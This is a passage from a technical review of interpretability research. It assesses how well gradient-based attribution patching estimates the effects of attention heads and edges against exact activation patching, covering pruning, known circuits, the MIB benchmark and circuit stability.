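Rescoring addresses the gap between removing one head and removing many. In the example with heads A, B and C, removing A leaves the right answer ahead by 1 logit and raises the gate gradient of B from 0.095 to 0.54, so a new ranking would protect B more strongly. But Greedy-Gnorm also uses a different score, based on weight gradients. Outperforming entropy-based and random removal therefore doesn't show whether the improvement comes from the rescoring or the score, or whether Michel and colleagues' score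 would do better with the same rescoring.

### Scoring by removal in a recent language model

Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, went back to ablation. Their method, Causal Attribution Pruning, works as follows:

1. Mask one head at a time and measure the rise in the loss on several hundred reasoning problems.
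2. Split the problems into three or five groups and take the median rise, so that a few extreme examples don't dominate.
3. Convert the results into factors between 1 and 10, with the highest factor for the most important head.
4. Multiply the size of each weight by the factor of its head. For feed-forward weights, use the average factor of the heads in the same layer.
5. Set the weights with the lowest products to zero, across the whole model.

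Causal Attribution Pruning removes individual weights, so most heads lose some weights but remain in the model. Sheth and colleagues compared it with Wanda, which ranks each weight by its size multiplied by the size of the input it receives. With 20% of the weights removed from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta language model, Causal Attribution Pruning scored 70.8% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge and Wanda scored 43.9%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Causal Attribution Pruning scored 65.4% and Wanda scored 72.1%.

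With 10% pruning, the method had beaten Wanda on GSM8K, 71.5% to 59.5%. Wanda's score then rose by more than 12 points when the amount of pruning doubled, which is hard to explain unless the test or the pruned model is unstable. A single comparison on these benchmarks is therefore limited evidence, whichever method wins.

Sheth and colleagues argue that gradients can be misleading because they reflect only local sensitivity. Even a clear win over Wanda would not settle whether ablation gives a better ranking than a gradient, because Wanda doesn't use gradients and differs from their method in how it treats every weight in the model. A simple test would be to replace the ablation scores in step 3 with gradient scores and leave everything else unchanged.

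The ablation scores fit the older finding that influence is unevenly spread across heads. In Llama-3, a small number of heads had much larger effects than the rest, especially in layers 11 to 14 and in the earliest and latest layers, while most heads in layers 15 to 27 had effects near zero. Effects were more evenly distributed in Mistral-7B-Instruct, where the most important heads were in the first few layers.

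### Heads that share keys and values

Sheth and colleagues removed weights rather than whole heads because heads in Llama-3 and Mistral can't be deleted as cleanly as those in BERT. Llama-3 and Mistral use grouped-query attention, which saves memory during text generation by having several heads share the same key and value matrices. These heads differ only in their queries and in their part of the output matrix.

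When heads share key and value matrices, setting one head's gate to 0 still works, and the gate gradient still estimates the effect. But deleting the head saves less memory, because the model must keep the shared matrices until every head in the group is removed. In Llama-3-8B, four heads share each pair of key and value matrices. If 40% of the heads were removed at random, a given group would lose all four less than 3% of the time. An engineer who wants to save memory may therefore prefer to remove whole groups, and would need a score for each group. By the linear approximation, the estimated effect of removing a group on one input is the sum of its heads' signed gate gradients. Summing the heads' importance scores would not give this estimate, because those scores are averages of absolute values.

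Scores based on weight gradients have a further problem, because the gradient on a shared value matrix combines the contributions of all four heads and can't be used to tell them apart. In Greedy-Gnorm's product of query, key and value gradients, two of the three factors would be the same for every head in a group, so only the gradient on the query matrix would determine which head was pruned first.

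## Evidence from patching one component at a time

A pruning curve tests a ranking of heads by removing many of them together. Patching tests the gradient estimates more strictly, because researchers can patch one component alone and compare the measured effect with the estimate for that component. Patching gives the exact effect of the replacement for the chosen prompts and metric, so any difference should be the error of the linear approximation. This test requires the exhaustive patching that the gradient method is meant to avoid, so much of the evidence comes from small models and short prompts.

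### Measures of agreement

Suppose four heads have true effects of 10, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and their gradient estimates are 5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the pairs of values follow a straight line, is 0.999. Yet the largest estimate is half the true effect, and the three small ones are in reverse order. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the ranks, is 0.2. These estimates are good enough to find the most important head, but not to measure its effect or rank the others.

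Kendall's tau, which also compares ranks, is the share of pairs of heads in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Its value here is 0. Both rank correlations treat a swap between two negligible heads like a swap between two important ones. Most heads in a large model have small effects on any one task, so a low rank correlation can be harmless.

Another option is to count how many of the heads with the largest true effects are also among those with the largest estimates. The count doesn't reflect the sizes of the effects or the order within each set. A missed head also counts the same whether its estimate ranks just below the cutoff or last.

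Zhang and Wang use a top-5 relative error, which is the average absolute error for the five heads with the largest true effects, divided by the range of true effects. A low percentage is good, but a high one is hard to interpret without a baseline. For example, if the five effects were 1.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 and the smallest effect in the model were 0, estimating zero for every head would give an error of 56%.

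### The cost of finding the largest effects

Kramár and colleagues measured how much patching it takes to find the most important components when the gradient sets the order. Let $T_K$ be the set of $K$ components with the largest true effects, $\text{rank}(n)$ the position of component $n$ in the estimated order, and $c_{\text{est}}$ the cost of the estimates in forward passes. The cost of finding and checking all $K$ is

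$$C(K) = c_{\text{est}} + \max_{n \in T_K} \text{rank}(n)$$

With a perfect order, this is $K$ patches plus the compute used for the estimates. A single component ranked far too low can account for most of the total. If nine of the ten largest effects are among the first 12 components on the list and the tenth is at position 400, finding all ten takes 400 patches, but finding nine takes at most 12. Kramár and colleagues therefore also report the compute needed to find 90% of the components.

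The experiments used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Each attention head's query, key, value and output at each position counted as separate components, and neurons were tested separately. One prompt pair asked which country a city is in, with Barcelona in one prompt and Beijing in the other. A second pair used a sentence about two people and a drink, like Nanda's about John and Mary, and a third consisted of two unrelated pieces of text. The experiments also used two larger sets of prompts, one with 120 pairs that had different names.

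Ranking components by gradient found the important ones with less compute than any alternative tested. The alternatives included patching components in random order, patching random subsets and inferring the individual effects, and patching large blocks, then searching within those that had large effects. Ranking by gradient was only somewhat less effective on the pair of unrelated texts, so its success doesn't seem to depend on closely matched prompts.

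Among attention components, the most serious misses were queries and keys. In Pythia-12B, on the pair about cities, many of them had large true effects but were ranked low by the estimate. Patching them often changed an attention weight a lot, which suggests a saturated softmax. Recomputing the softmax for queries and keys gave most of the improvement in this test. GradDrop, which deletes paths through one layer at a time to reduce cancellation, mainly recovered a few badly underestimated neurons. The misses were a small minority of the important components, so they matter much less when the aim is to find 90% of those components.

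GradDrop's extra backward passes also increase the compute needed up front, so it is a poor choice when plain attribution patching has produced no false negatives. It helped less on the larger sets of prompts.

On those sets, the true score is the absolute value of a component's average effect, but the estimated score is the average of the absolute values of its estimated effects. A component with effects of $+1$ and $-1$ on two prompts has a true score of 0 but an estimated score of 1, even if the gradient estimates both effects exactly. This puts some unimportant components too high on the list, so checking it takes a few extra patches.

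Kramár and colleagues looked only at ranks and did not test whether the estimated effects were the right size. Their method doesn't need accurate sizes, because patching supplies them:

1. Estimate the effect of every component with the gradient, and sort by absolute size.
2. Patch the components one at a time from the top of the list, and keep the measured effects.
3. Patch random subsets of the remaining components. For each component, compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't.
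4. Use these differences to calculate an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the largest effect among the components not yet patched individually.

The third step assumes that the effects of patching several components roughly add up. This assumption fails if two heads can replace each other. Kramár and colleagues tried this check on components outside the top 1,024. On a single prompt pair, the upper limit settled near the largest missed effect fairly early. On many pairs, the check took much less computation than patching 1,024 components on each pair.

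### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang measured the size of the error for head outputs on three tasks in five model families. The names task uses sentences like Nanda's, and the paired prompt swaps the names. In the years task, the model continues a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should favour numbers above 32. In the facts task, it completes a factual statement. In the years and facts tasks, the paired prompt has a random token at position 3. The metric is the log probability of the correct next token.

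The table gives the top-5 relative error in percent, first for plain attribution patching and then after the five-step curvature correction.

| Model | Names | Years | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 18.1 → 3.0 | 44.1 → 23.3 | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3 → 18.0 | 35.7 → 21.5 | 68.7 → 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 → 2.9 | – | 41.6 → 32.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5 → 6.6 | – | 51.7 → 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 → 3.5 | 19.5 → 6.5 | 53.2 → 48.7 |
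| Gemma-2-9B | – | – | 60.8 → 56.9 |

Zhang and Wang also list an error of 7.4% for Gemma-2-2B on the years task. But the task needs each two-digit number to be a single token, and they note that Gemma's tokenizer splits these numbers. The model's median error over all heads on a general set of prompts is also 7.4%, so the listed figure may not be a top-5 error on the years task.

The gradient estimate is off by 15 to 22% on names, and the correction removes most of that error in every model except Pythia-410M. On facts, the estimate is off by 42 to 69%, and the correction barely reduces the error.

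Errors are much smaller for the typical head. In four models, the median error over all heads was 4 to 7%, and one correction step reduced it by 72 to 90%. The paper's text presents those reductions as top-5 results, but the reductions in its own top-5 figures are smaller. One step reduced the top-5 error by a third for GPT-2 on names and by 6% for Gemma-2-9B on facts.

The errors on facts are puzzling. Both averaging the gradient along one head's own path and the curvature correction should converge on the exact effect as the number of points or steps grows. With ten points, averaging still had an error on facts of 40.6% for Gemma-2-2B, 63.9% for Pythia-410M and 32.0% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. All three are within half a percentage point of the error from the five-step correction. On names in Pythia-410M, using 35 points instead of 10 raised the error from 17.3% to 18.5%.

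Two methods that should both approach the true effect therefore ended up with nearly the same error. Curvature alone doesn't explain this well. The estimates and the patching experiments may have differed in another way, such as numerical precision. Zhang and Wang kept gradients at 32-bit precision but used mixed precision elsewhere, so rounding may have affected the measured effects. The figures for facts may therefore overstate the error of the gradient itself.

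A separate test used 49 pairs of factual prompts that swap one real thing for another, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. One correction step reduced the average absolute error over all heads by 54% in GPT-2 and 59% in Pythia-410M. That average isn't comparable with the top-5 error, but the result suggests that correction can sometimes reduce the gradient's errors on factual prompts.

### Ranks and warnings

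The gradient ordered heads better than it estimated the sizes of their effects. Zhang and Wang averaged absolute scores over prompts and found that Kendall's tau ranged from 0.35 for Pythia-410M on names to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B on facts, which means that about 68% and 86% of pairs of heads were in the right order. The highest tau came from a task on which the top-5 error was above 50%. One correction step never changed tau by more than 0.015.

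The estimates were less accurate on single prompts. The overlap between the five heads with the largest estimates and the five with the largest true effects averaged 78 to 88% on names, but only 31 to 47% on facts. Gemma-2-2B averaged 47% on facts, even though its tau was high after averaging over prompts. Random errors on individual prompts would produce this pattern, because averaging reduces them.

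Zhang and Wang's reliability score is meant to warn of bad estimates by comparing the curvature correction with the original estimate. They tested it on 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if its relative error was above 50%. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the measurements, including 89% of the bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad.

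These percentages imply that about 160 of every 1,000 estimates are bad. The threshold would flag 400, including about 144 bad ones, and miss about 18 bad ones among the other 600. Flagged estimates are therefore worth checking by patching, and the rest are probably acceptable. Many of the false alarms probably involve tiny effects, since the score separated good from bad estimates almost perfectly within each of the top three quartiles of components, whether Zhang and Wang sorted them by the size of the change or by the size of the true effect.

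### A head that the gradient ranked too low

As described earlier, attribution patching put the effect of L4H11 (head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small, counting both from 0) at less than a quarter of its true size. Over 50 prompts from the names task, the head's true effect was the 7th largest among the model's 144 heads, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. Someone patching heads in the estimated order would have to test 27 heads to reach it.

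This mistake accounts for most of the disagreement between the two sets of top heads. The gradient missed only L4H11 among the true top 15, top 20 and top 26 heads. Among the true top 10, it missed L4H11 and one other head.

One curvature correction raised L4H11 to 12th, which completed the top 15, 20 and 26. Zhang and Wang credit this correction with better recovery at every cutoff. But L4H11 was still outside the top 10, so the improvement from 8 heads to 9 at that cutoff must have come from the other head.

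L4H11's reliability score was far above the threshold, so the warning worked in this case. Zhang and Wang say that attribution patching tends to underestimate heads with large activations, because replacing their outputs makes a large change. In a model this small, patching all 144 heads would have avoided the problem.

### A check in a 70-billion-parameter model

Exhaustive patching is also possible in much larger models if each head is patched at all positions at once. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) compared the heads of language models with recordings of human brain activity. The task was to complete abstract sequences, such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. To find the heads that mattered for the answer, they averaged each head's output over intact prompts, patched that average into prompts with scrambled sequences, and measured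 the probability of the right answer.

In Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads, the gradient estimates and the patching effects had a Pearson correlation of 0.983 but a Spearman correlation of 0.60. The two methods shared 95% of their top 20 heads, 90% of their top 50 and 91% of their top 150. Two random sets of 150 heads would share about 3%.

This resembles the example with four heads. A few large effects can produce a high Pearson correlation, while the thousands of heads with small effects determine most of the Spearman correlation. The gradient worked very well here for finding important heads. Showing that one minor head matters more than another would require direct patching.

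Pinier and colleagues then used attribution patching in 16 other models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, most of them from the Llama and Qwen families, without repeating the comparison with activation patching. Across all 17 models, removing the 12.5% of heads with the highest scores lowered accuracy by about 43 percentage points more than removing the same number at random. The high-scoring heads were therefore important to the models' performance, but this result can't show whether the estimated effects were accurate.

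### Two models that control robots

The largest difference between models comes from robotics. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, which both produce movements from camera images and a written instruction. Wulff and Cangelosi altered the instruction, for example by changing "left" to "right" or deleting it. They then patched activations from the original instruction into the altered run and measured how much the error in the predicted movement changed.

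For GR00T, the gradient estimates and the true effects had a Pearson correlation of 0.946 and a Spearman correlation of 0.972. For π0.5, the correlations were 0.089 and 0.097, so the gradient estimates barely predicted the true effects.

This experiment patched the whole attention output of a layer, which is the sum of its heads' outputs. Replacing all the heads together makes a larger change than replacing one, so a linear approximation is more likely to fail. The π0.5 result shows that estimates for whole layers can be poor, but it doesn't show that estimates for the model's individual heads would be equally poor. The GR00T result shows that estimates for whole layers can also be accurate.

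The gradient's worst errors in π0.5 came from getting the direction of an effect wrong. In four layers, it predicted an effect close to zero or slightly positive, but patching strongly reduced the movement error. The likely cause is nonlinearity in the later part of the network. The squared-error metric is also nonlinear, but it can't be the cause because it curves upward. If the network were linear, the true effect would therefore be higher than the estimate, but it was much lower.

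Leaving out the changes of direction raised the Spearman correlation only to 0.25 and hardly changed the Pearson correlation. It isn't clear which layers were responsible for the rest of the disagreement. Wulff and Cangelosi report in one passage that the worst underestimates were in early layers, but in another that the other kinds of changed instruction caused growing underestimates in later layers.

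### Learning the error from a few exact measurements

If gradient-based estimates have similar errors across prompts, a few patching experiments could correct many of them. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) tested this idea. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and a component's error on one set of prompts predicted its error on another well. Most of these errors were not centred on zero, so averaging over prompts would not remove them.

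For attention heads, their correction works as follows:

1. Choose some calibration prompts, and patch the heads with the largest estimates on each.
2. For every patched head, subtract the estimate from the true effect, and average these errors over the calibration prompts.
3. On new prompts, average the head's gradient estimates and add its average error. Leave heads that were never patched uncorrected.

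On factual prompts, correcting the gradient estimates with measured effects from only 13 to 18% of the heads reduced the error of the average effects by 75 to 79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Using the measured effects directly as the averages gave 6 to 15 times as much error as this correction.

The same method raised the error by 52% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the names task. Subtracting a correction $c$ from a head's true average error $E$ leaves an error of $E - c$, so the correction helps only if $c$ has the same sign as $E$ and is less than twice as large. The calibration step patches a head mainly on prompts where its estimate is large, and those prompts may be unusual. Suppose a head's error is $+0.3$ on the 20% of prompts with large estimates and $-0.1$ on the rest. The true average is $-0.02$, but the learned correction is $+0.3$, which leaves an error of $-0.32$. Zhang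 and colleagues consider this selection bias the likely explanation. Calibrating on randomly chosen prompts would avoid it, but would need more patches to cover the same heads.

They also used past errors to decide which heads to patch on each new prompt. This learned selection did not consistently beat patching the heads with the largest estimates. For 10,000 prompts and the same total compute, learned selection with 16 patches per prompt lowered the error by 12% for Qwen3-8B on names, but raised it by 29% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On facts, it raised the error by about 20% in both models.

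Another obstacle is the computation needed to learn the correction. Where correcting average effects helped, Zhang and colleagues estimate that it takes 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as the learning used. The correction also didn't clearly improve identification of the ten heads with the largest average effects. It is therefore most useful for measuring the sizes of many effects accurately over thousands of prompts.

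Estimates for neurons can be corrected without data from earlier prompts, because the errors of many neurons on one prompt have the same sign. Zhang and colleagues patched a small sample of neurons, including some with small estimates, and shifted the estimates for all the unpatched neurons by the sample's median error. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26% compared with spending the same time on patching the neurons with the largest estimates. Calculating the shift from the neurons with the largest estimates usually made the other estimates worse, so the sample has to represent ordinary neurons.

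### Settings that predict good agreement

Model size is a poor predictor of how accurate the gradient estimates are. Llama-3.1-8B has about 65 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small, yet the gradient's error on names is almost the same in both. In Llama-3.1-70B, the sets of top-ranked heads from gradients and from patching agreed at least as well as those in most of the smaller models.

The gradient estimate should be more accurate for a head's output than for its queries and keys, unless the software recomputes the softmax. It is also more reliable for single heads than for whole layers. For layers, Kramár and colleagues suggest ordinary patching, which is usually practical because there are few of them.

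Gradient estimates agree with patching better when averaged over many prompts than on a single prompt, except where a head's error has the same sign across prompts. On a single factual prompt, the gradient's list of the top five heads is unreliable. The average ranking over a few hundred similar prompts is much more reliable, but patching is still needed to measure the size of an important head's effect.

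The accuracy of the gradient estimate also depends on the replacement value, which matters especially when estimating the effect of removing a head. Zhang and Wang compared replacing activations with zeros and replacing them with activations from another prompt. Zeros gave the larger median error in four of five comparisons. The biggest gap was for GPT-2 on names, with 13.2% for zeros and 4.9% for another prompt. Pythia-410M was the exception, with 9.4% for zeros and 13.3% for another prompt. Good agreement on patching is therefore only moderate evidence that the gradient will predict the effect of deleting a head.

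None of these rules would have predicted that the gradient would work for GR00T and fail for π0.5. For attention heads, a direct check is practical. Patching all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 20 prompt pairs takes about 20,000 forward passes. That is enough to see whether patching and the gradient identify the same top heads on a new task before using the gradient alone on thousands of prompts.

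## Evidence from known circuits

To test whether gradients can help explain how heads work together, researchers take a behaviour whose circuit someone has already traced by hand or built into the model, and check whether gradient scores identify the same heads and connections. Patching one head at a time tests only whether the gradient estimates that head's effect correctly.

### The indirect-object circuit

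The standard example is Nanda's kind of sentence, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The formal name of this task is indirect object identification, because "Mary" is the indirect object of "gave". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 Small gets the answer. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads and works in three stages:

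1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. Duplicate-token heads do this by attending directly to the first "John". Previous-token heads and induction heads reach the same result in two hops, through the word that follows the first "John".
2. At the last word, "to", S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) pick up this information and add it to the residual stream. It changes the queries of later heads so that they attend less to "John".
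3. Name-mover heads, also at "to", attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The circuit also includes negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to, and backup heads, which do little until someone removes the name movers.

L4H11, the head that attribution patching ranked far too low, belongs to this circuit. The list of heads isn't entirely settled, though. Zhang and Wang outline 23 known circuit heads in one figure and plot 18 in another, the number left when the eight backup heads are removed from the full circuit. Their circuit-recovery scores measure overlap with the heads that have the largest patching effects, not with the hand-found list.

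### From heads to connections

S-inhibition heads matter because their output changes where the name mover heads attend, not because they supply the word "Mary" themselves. A score for the whole head can't show this, so researchers also score edges, where an edge is one component's output as it enters one particular later component.

The input to a component is the sum of everything that earlier components added to the residual stream. Patching the edge from $u$ to $v$ means replacing $u$'s term in the input to $v$ and leaving that term unchanged in the inputs to all other components. Each head has separate inputs for its query, key and value, which increases the number of edges. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, and patching them all takes one forward pass per edge for each pair of prompts.

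Syed and colleagues replaced those passes with edge attribution patching. Write $x_v$ for the input to $v$, and $o_u$ and $r_u$ for the sender's output on the clean and corrupted prompts. The estimated effect of corrupting the edge is

$$\hat\Delta_{u\to v} = (r_u - o_u)\cdot g_v, \qquad g_v = \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v}$$

summed over token positions. As with heads, two forward passes and one backward pass are enough. The method then sorts the edges by absolute score and keeps the top $k$ as the circuit.

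The attribution patching score of a head's output is the sum of the signed scores of the edges that leave the head, because the gradient at the output is the sum of the gradients at the inputs it feeds. So a head with two outgoing edges that score $+0.8$ and $-0.7$ scores only 0.1. A ranking of heads might drop it, even though both edges would be near the top of a ranking of edges.

### Matching circuits found by hand

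Syed and colleagues compared their method with ACDC, an automated search that patches edges and discards those with little effect. They checked both against circuits that researchers had found by hand for three tasks, which were predicting a name, predicting a year, and completing a Python function's documentation. For every cutoff, they plotted the share of the circuit's edges recovered against the share of other edges wrongly included. A larger area under this curve means a better ranking of the edges.

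The gradient method had the largest area under the curve on two tasks, and ACDC had the largest on the third. On the names task, only six edges with scores beyond $\pm 0.25$ were outside the circuit found by hand. The gradient method also needed far less computation, though the paper overstates the gap when it says that the number of forward passes ACDC needs grows exponentially with the number of components. ACDC tests each edge about once, so the number of passes grows roughly with the square of the number of components.

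Edge attribution patching only approximates patching, yet it beats ACDC, which uses real patching, probably because the two methods search differently. ACDC leaves rejected edges corrupted while it tests the others, so an early mistake can affect later decisions, while edge attribution patching scores every edge in the intact model. The accuracy of the gradient scores doesn't explain the result, since in the small four-layer model for the documentation task they accounted for only 27% of the variation in the exact effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). The circuits themselves also depend on choices people made when drawing them, and Syed and colleagues call them imperfect.

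The line of best fit had a slope of 0.53, but this doesn't establish their further conclusion that the gradient makes effects look about twice as large as they are. The slope of a least-squares line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. An $R^2$ of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so the estimates and the true effects had almost the same standard deviation. Random error in the estimates would produce that slope without any general tendency to overestimate. The few largest outliers were real overestimates, caused by curvature between the clean and corrupted activations.

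Running ACDC on the edges that the gradient had kept improved the match further.

### Overlap and faithfulness

A circuit can contain the right heads and still not work. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) measured this directly by corrupting every edge outside the circuit and checking how much of the model's performance remained:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(C)$ is the metric when only the circuit $C$ is intact, $m(M)$ is its value for the whole model, and $m(\varnothing)$ is its value with every edge corrupted.

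In the running example, a circuit with the right heads could still score badly. If it includes the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but leaves out the edges between them, the name movers no longer receive information about which name to avoid. The overlap in heads would be perfect, but the circuit could not select between "John" and "Mary".

To find more faithful circuits, the paper proposed averaging the gradient along a path. Let $e$ and $e'$ be the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) of the clean and corrupted prompts. The integrated version of the edge score is

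$$\hat\Delta^{\text{IG}}_{u\to v} = (r_u - o_u)\cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_v\Bigl(e' + \tfrac{k}{K}(e - e')\Bigr)$$

where $g_v(\cdot)$ is the gradient at $v$'s input when the model runs on the interpolated embeddings. It takes $K$ forward and backward passes for all the edges together. The circuits it found were more faithful than those from the plain gradient, even though both kinds overlapped heavily with earlier circuits.

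Averaging gradients along the path also works with KL divergence, a metric the plain version can't use. KL divergence, ACDC's original metric, measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the clean run. It reaches its minimum, zero, at the clean run, so every gradient there is zero, and Syed and colleagues had to use other metrics. Suppose the divergence grows as $\lambda^2$ when the input moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way to the corrupted prompt. The slope at the start is 0, but the average slope along the path is 1, which equals the total change.

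However, the averaged score isn't a better estimate of the effect of patching one edge. As Zhang and Wang point out, all the activations move along the path together, so the score mixes an edge's own effect with its interactions with other edges. This could help when the aim is to find a faithful circuit, because the faithfulness test corrupts thousands of edges at once.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

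Until 2025, researchers mostly chose their own tasks, cutoffs and metrics, so their results were hard to compare. *MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a common test with four tasks and five models. One of its two tracks scores methods for finding circuits. In the original comparison, attribution methods and methods that learn which edges to mask performed best on that track.

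The circuit track uses two metrics, both computed by measuring the faithfulness of circuits that range in size from a tiny share of the edges to all of them. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better. The method keeps the edges with the highest signed scores for CPR and those with the largest absolute scores for CMD.

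Zhang and Wang ran newer comparisons using the benchmark's official evaluator. The table gives results for edge attribution patching (plain), its integrated version (averaged), and their five-step curvature correction (corrected).

| Model and task | CPR: plain | CPR: averaged | CPR: corrected | CMD: plain | CMD: averaged | CMD: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 1.19 | 1.83 | 2.24 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.025 |
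| Qwen2.5-0.5B, names | 0.27 | 1.64 | 1.76 | 0.041 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 0.086 | 0.070 | 0.027 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 1.28 | 3.29 | 2.15 | 0.045 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.97 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.051 |
| Gemma-2-2B, easy science questions | 1.43 | 1.60 | 1.94 | 0.037 | 0.043 | 0.017 |

Averaging the gradient raised CPR in all six settings. It improved CMD in GPT-2 and Qwen but made it slightly worse in all three Gemma settings. The corrected version was best on both scores in five settings and on neither in the sixth, names in Gemma-2-2B.

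The two scores favour different circuits. A circuit that copied the model's behaviour perfectly would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. A CPR of 3.29 means that the circuits, averaged over all sizes, moved the metric more than three times as far from its corrupted value as the whole model did. A circuit can do this by leaving out components that work against the right answer. In GPT-2 Small, dropping the negative name movers would raise CPR, although Wang, Variengien and colleagues include them because the model uses them. CMD penalises that omission, so it is the better score for judging how well a circuit explains what the model does.

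Both scores are also largely insensitive to the quality of small circuits. A method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 0 until they contained 2% of the edges, and 1 from there on, would have a CMD of 0.02, better than every GPT-2 result in the table. But 2% of GPT-2 Small's edges is about 650, and people who want to understand a circuit usually hope for fewer.

Zhang and Wang computed the corrected scores for each edge in isolation. As with heads, this should take more computation than patching each edge directly, so the results show what more accurate scores can achieve, not a way to save computation. On GPT-2 Small, plain edge attribution patching took 1.6 seconds for 100 examples, and the averaged version took 4.9 seconds.

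Other methods change the backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) introduced relevance patching in *RelP*. It keeps the difference between two activations but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, which Voita and colleagues had used to rank attention heads in translation models. Relevance patching needs no path of interpolated inputs. Zhang and Wang credit it with improving faithfulness in circuit discovery but left it out of their comparison because it scores components at a different level of detail. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) instead explored ensembles of existing methods.

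### Circuits built into a model

Circuits found by hand are an unreliable ground truth because the researchers may have missed something. InterpBench (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by training small transformers to contain a chosen circuit. It assigns each step of an algorithm to particular components. During training, it replaces a component's activation with its value on another input and penalises the model unless the output changes exactly as the algorithm's would. It also penalises any change in output when it replaces the activations of components outside the circuit.

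*MIB* includes a model with a built-in version of the names circuit. Because the correct edges are known, the benchmark can score a method by the area under the same curve that Syed and colleagues used, without relying on human judgement.

Models trained to contain a known circuit are a demanding test for gradients in particular. Training makes it harmless to fully swap a component outside the circuit, but this only fixes the metric at the two ends of the swap. The metric could still have a nonzero slope at the starting point and return to the same value at the other end, which would give a harmless component a high gradient score. The weakness of the design is that models such as GPT-2 and Llama weren't trained this way. They have backup heads and components with several functions, so a method could do well on tidy circuits and badly on these models.

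### How much the circuit changes

A circuit diagram usually comes from one set of prompts and one choice of settings. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) asked how much the diagram would change if those choices did. They tested GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on tasks involving names, years and subject-verb agreement. For each setting, they resampled the original prompts with replacement to make 100 new datasets and reran the whole search on each. They also paraphrased prompts, varied the corruption, replaced the mean over prompts with the median, and switched between plain and averaged gradients.

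To compare two circuits, they computed the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number of edges in at least one of them. Two circuits of 200 edges each that share 150 have an index of $150/250 = 0.6$. They also measured how often each circuit's answer differed from the full model's, since two circuits with few edges in common can still behave alike.

Méloux and colleagues found instability at every stage. Even the exact effect of patching an edge, which was feasible to compute only for GPT-2 Small on the names task, varied a lot from prompt to prompt. The gradient approximations added more noise, and small changes in data or settings produced very different circuits. When they varied many settings at once on the years task, no method consistently produced more similar circuits than the others.

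Variation between prompts makes edges near the circuit's cutoff less reliable than edges well above it. Suppose an edge has an average effect of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.1 across prompts. Over 100 prompts, the standard error of the average is 0.01. If the cutoff is also 0.02, the edge will appear in about half of the resampled circuits. An edge with an average effect of 0.1 and the same standard deviation is eight standard errors above the cutoff and will almost always appear. So the Jaccard index can be low because many edges near the cutoff change between resampled circuits, even if the edges well above it stay the same. Reporting how often each edge appears would show whether this is happening. Méloux and colleagues recommend routine resampling and reporting stability figures.

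Using more prompts can't remove the differences that come from settings, because some settings change what is being measured. For example, mean ablation and patching from a corrupted prompt remove different information, so there is no reason to expect the same circuit from both.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) builds resampling into the search by repeating it with random parts of the dataset deleted and keeping only the components that turn up often enough. With 1,000 deletions per run, circuits from 40 random seeds had an average Jaccard index of 0.973 over 100 image classes. High agreement is expected because the seeds changed only which parts of the data were deleted, and each run averaged over many deletions. Language-model circuits may also be less stable than these image-classification circuits.

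### Why GIM does worse on single heads

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) introduced GIM, a modified gradient designed for finding circuits, and reported the best results at the time on the benchmark's circuit track. But when Zhang and Wang used GIM to estimate the effects of single heads, it did significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task.

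GIM corrects for a kind of compensation inside the softmax. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.49 on each of two tokens that carry the same useful information, and 0.02 on a third that carries none. The metric rises by 1 for each unit of weight on either useful token. The slope of the metric with respect to one useful token's attention score is $0.49 \times (1 - 0.98)$, or about 0.01. Lowering that score barely changes the metric, because the softmax moves the weight to the other useful token.

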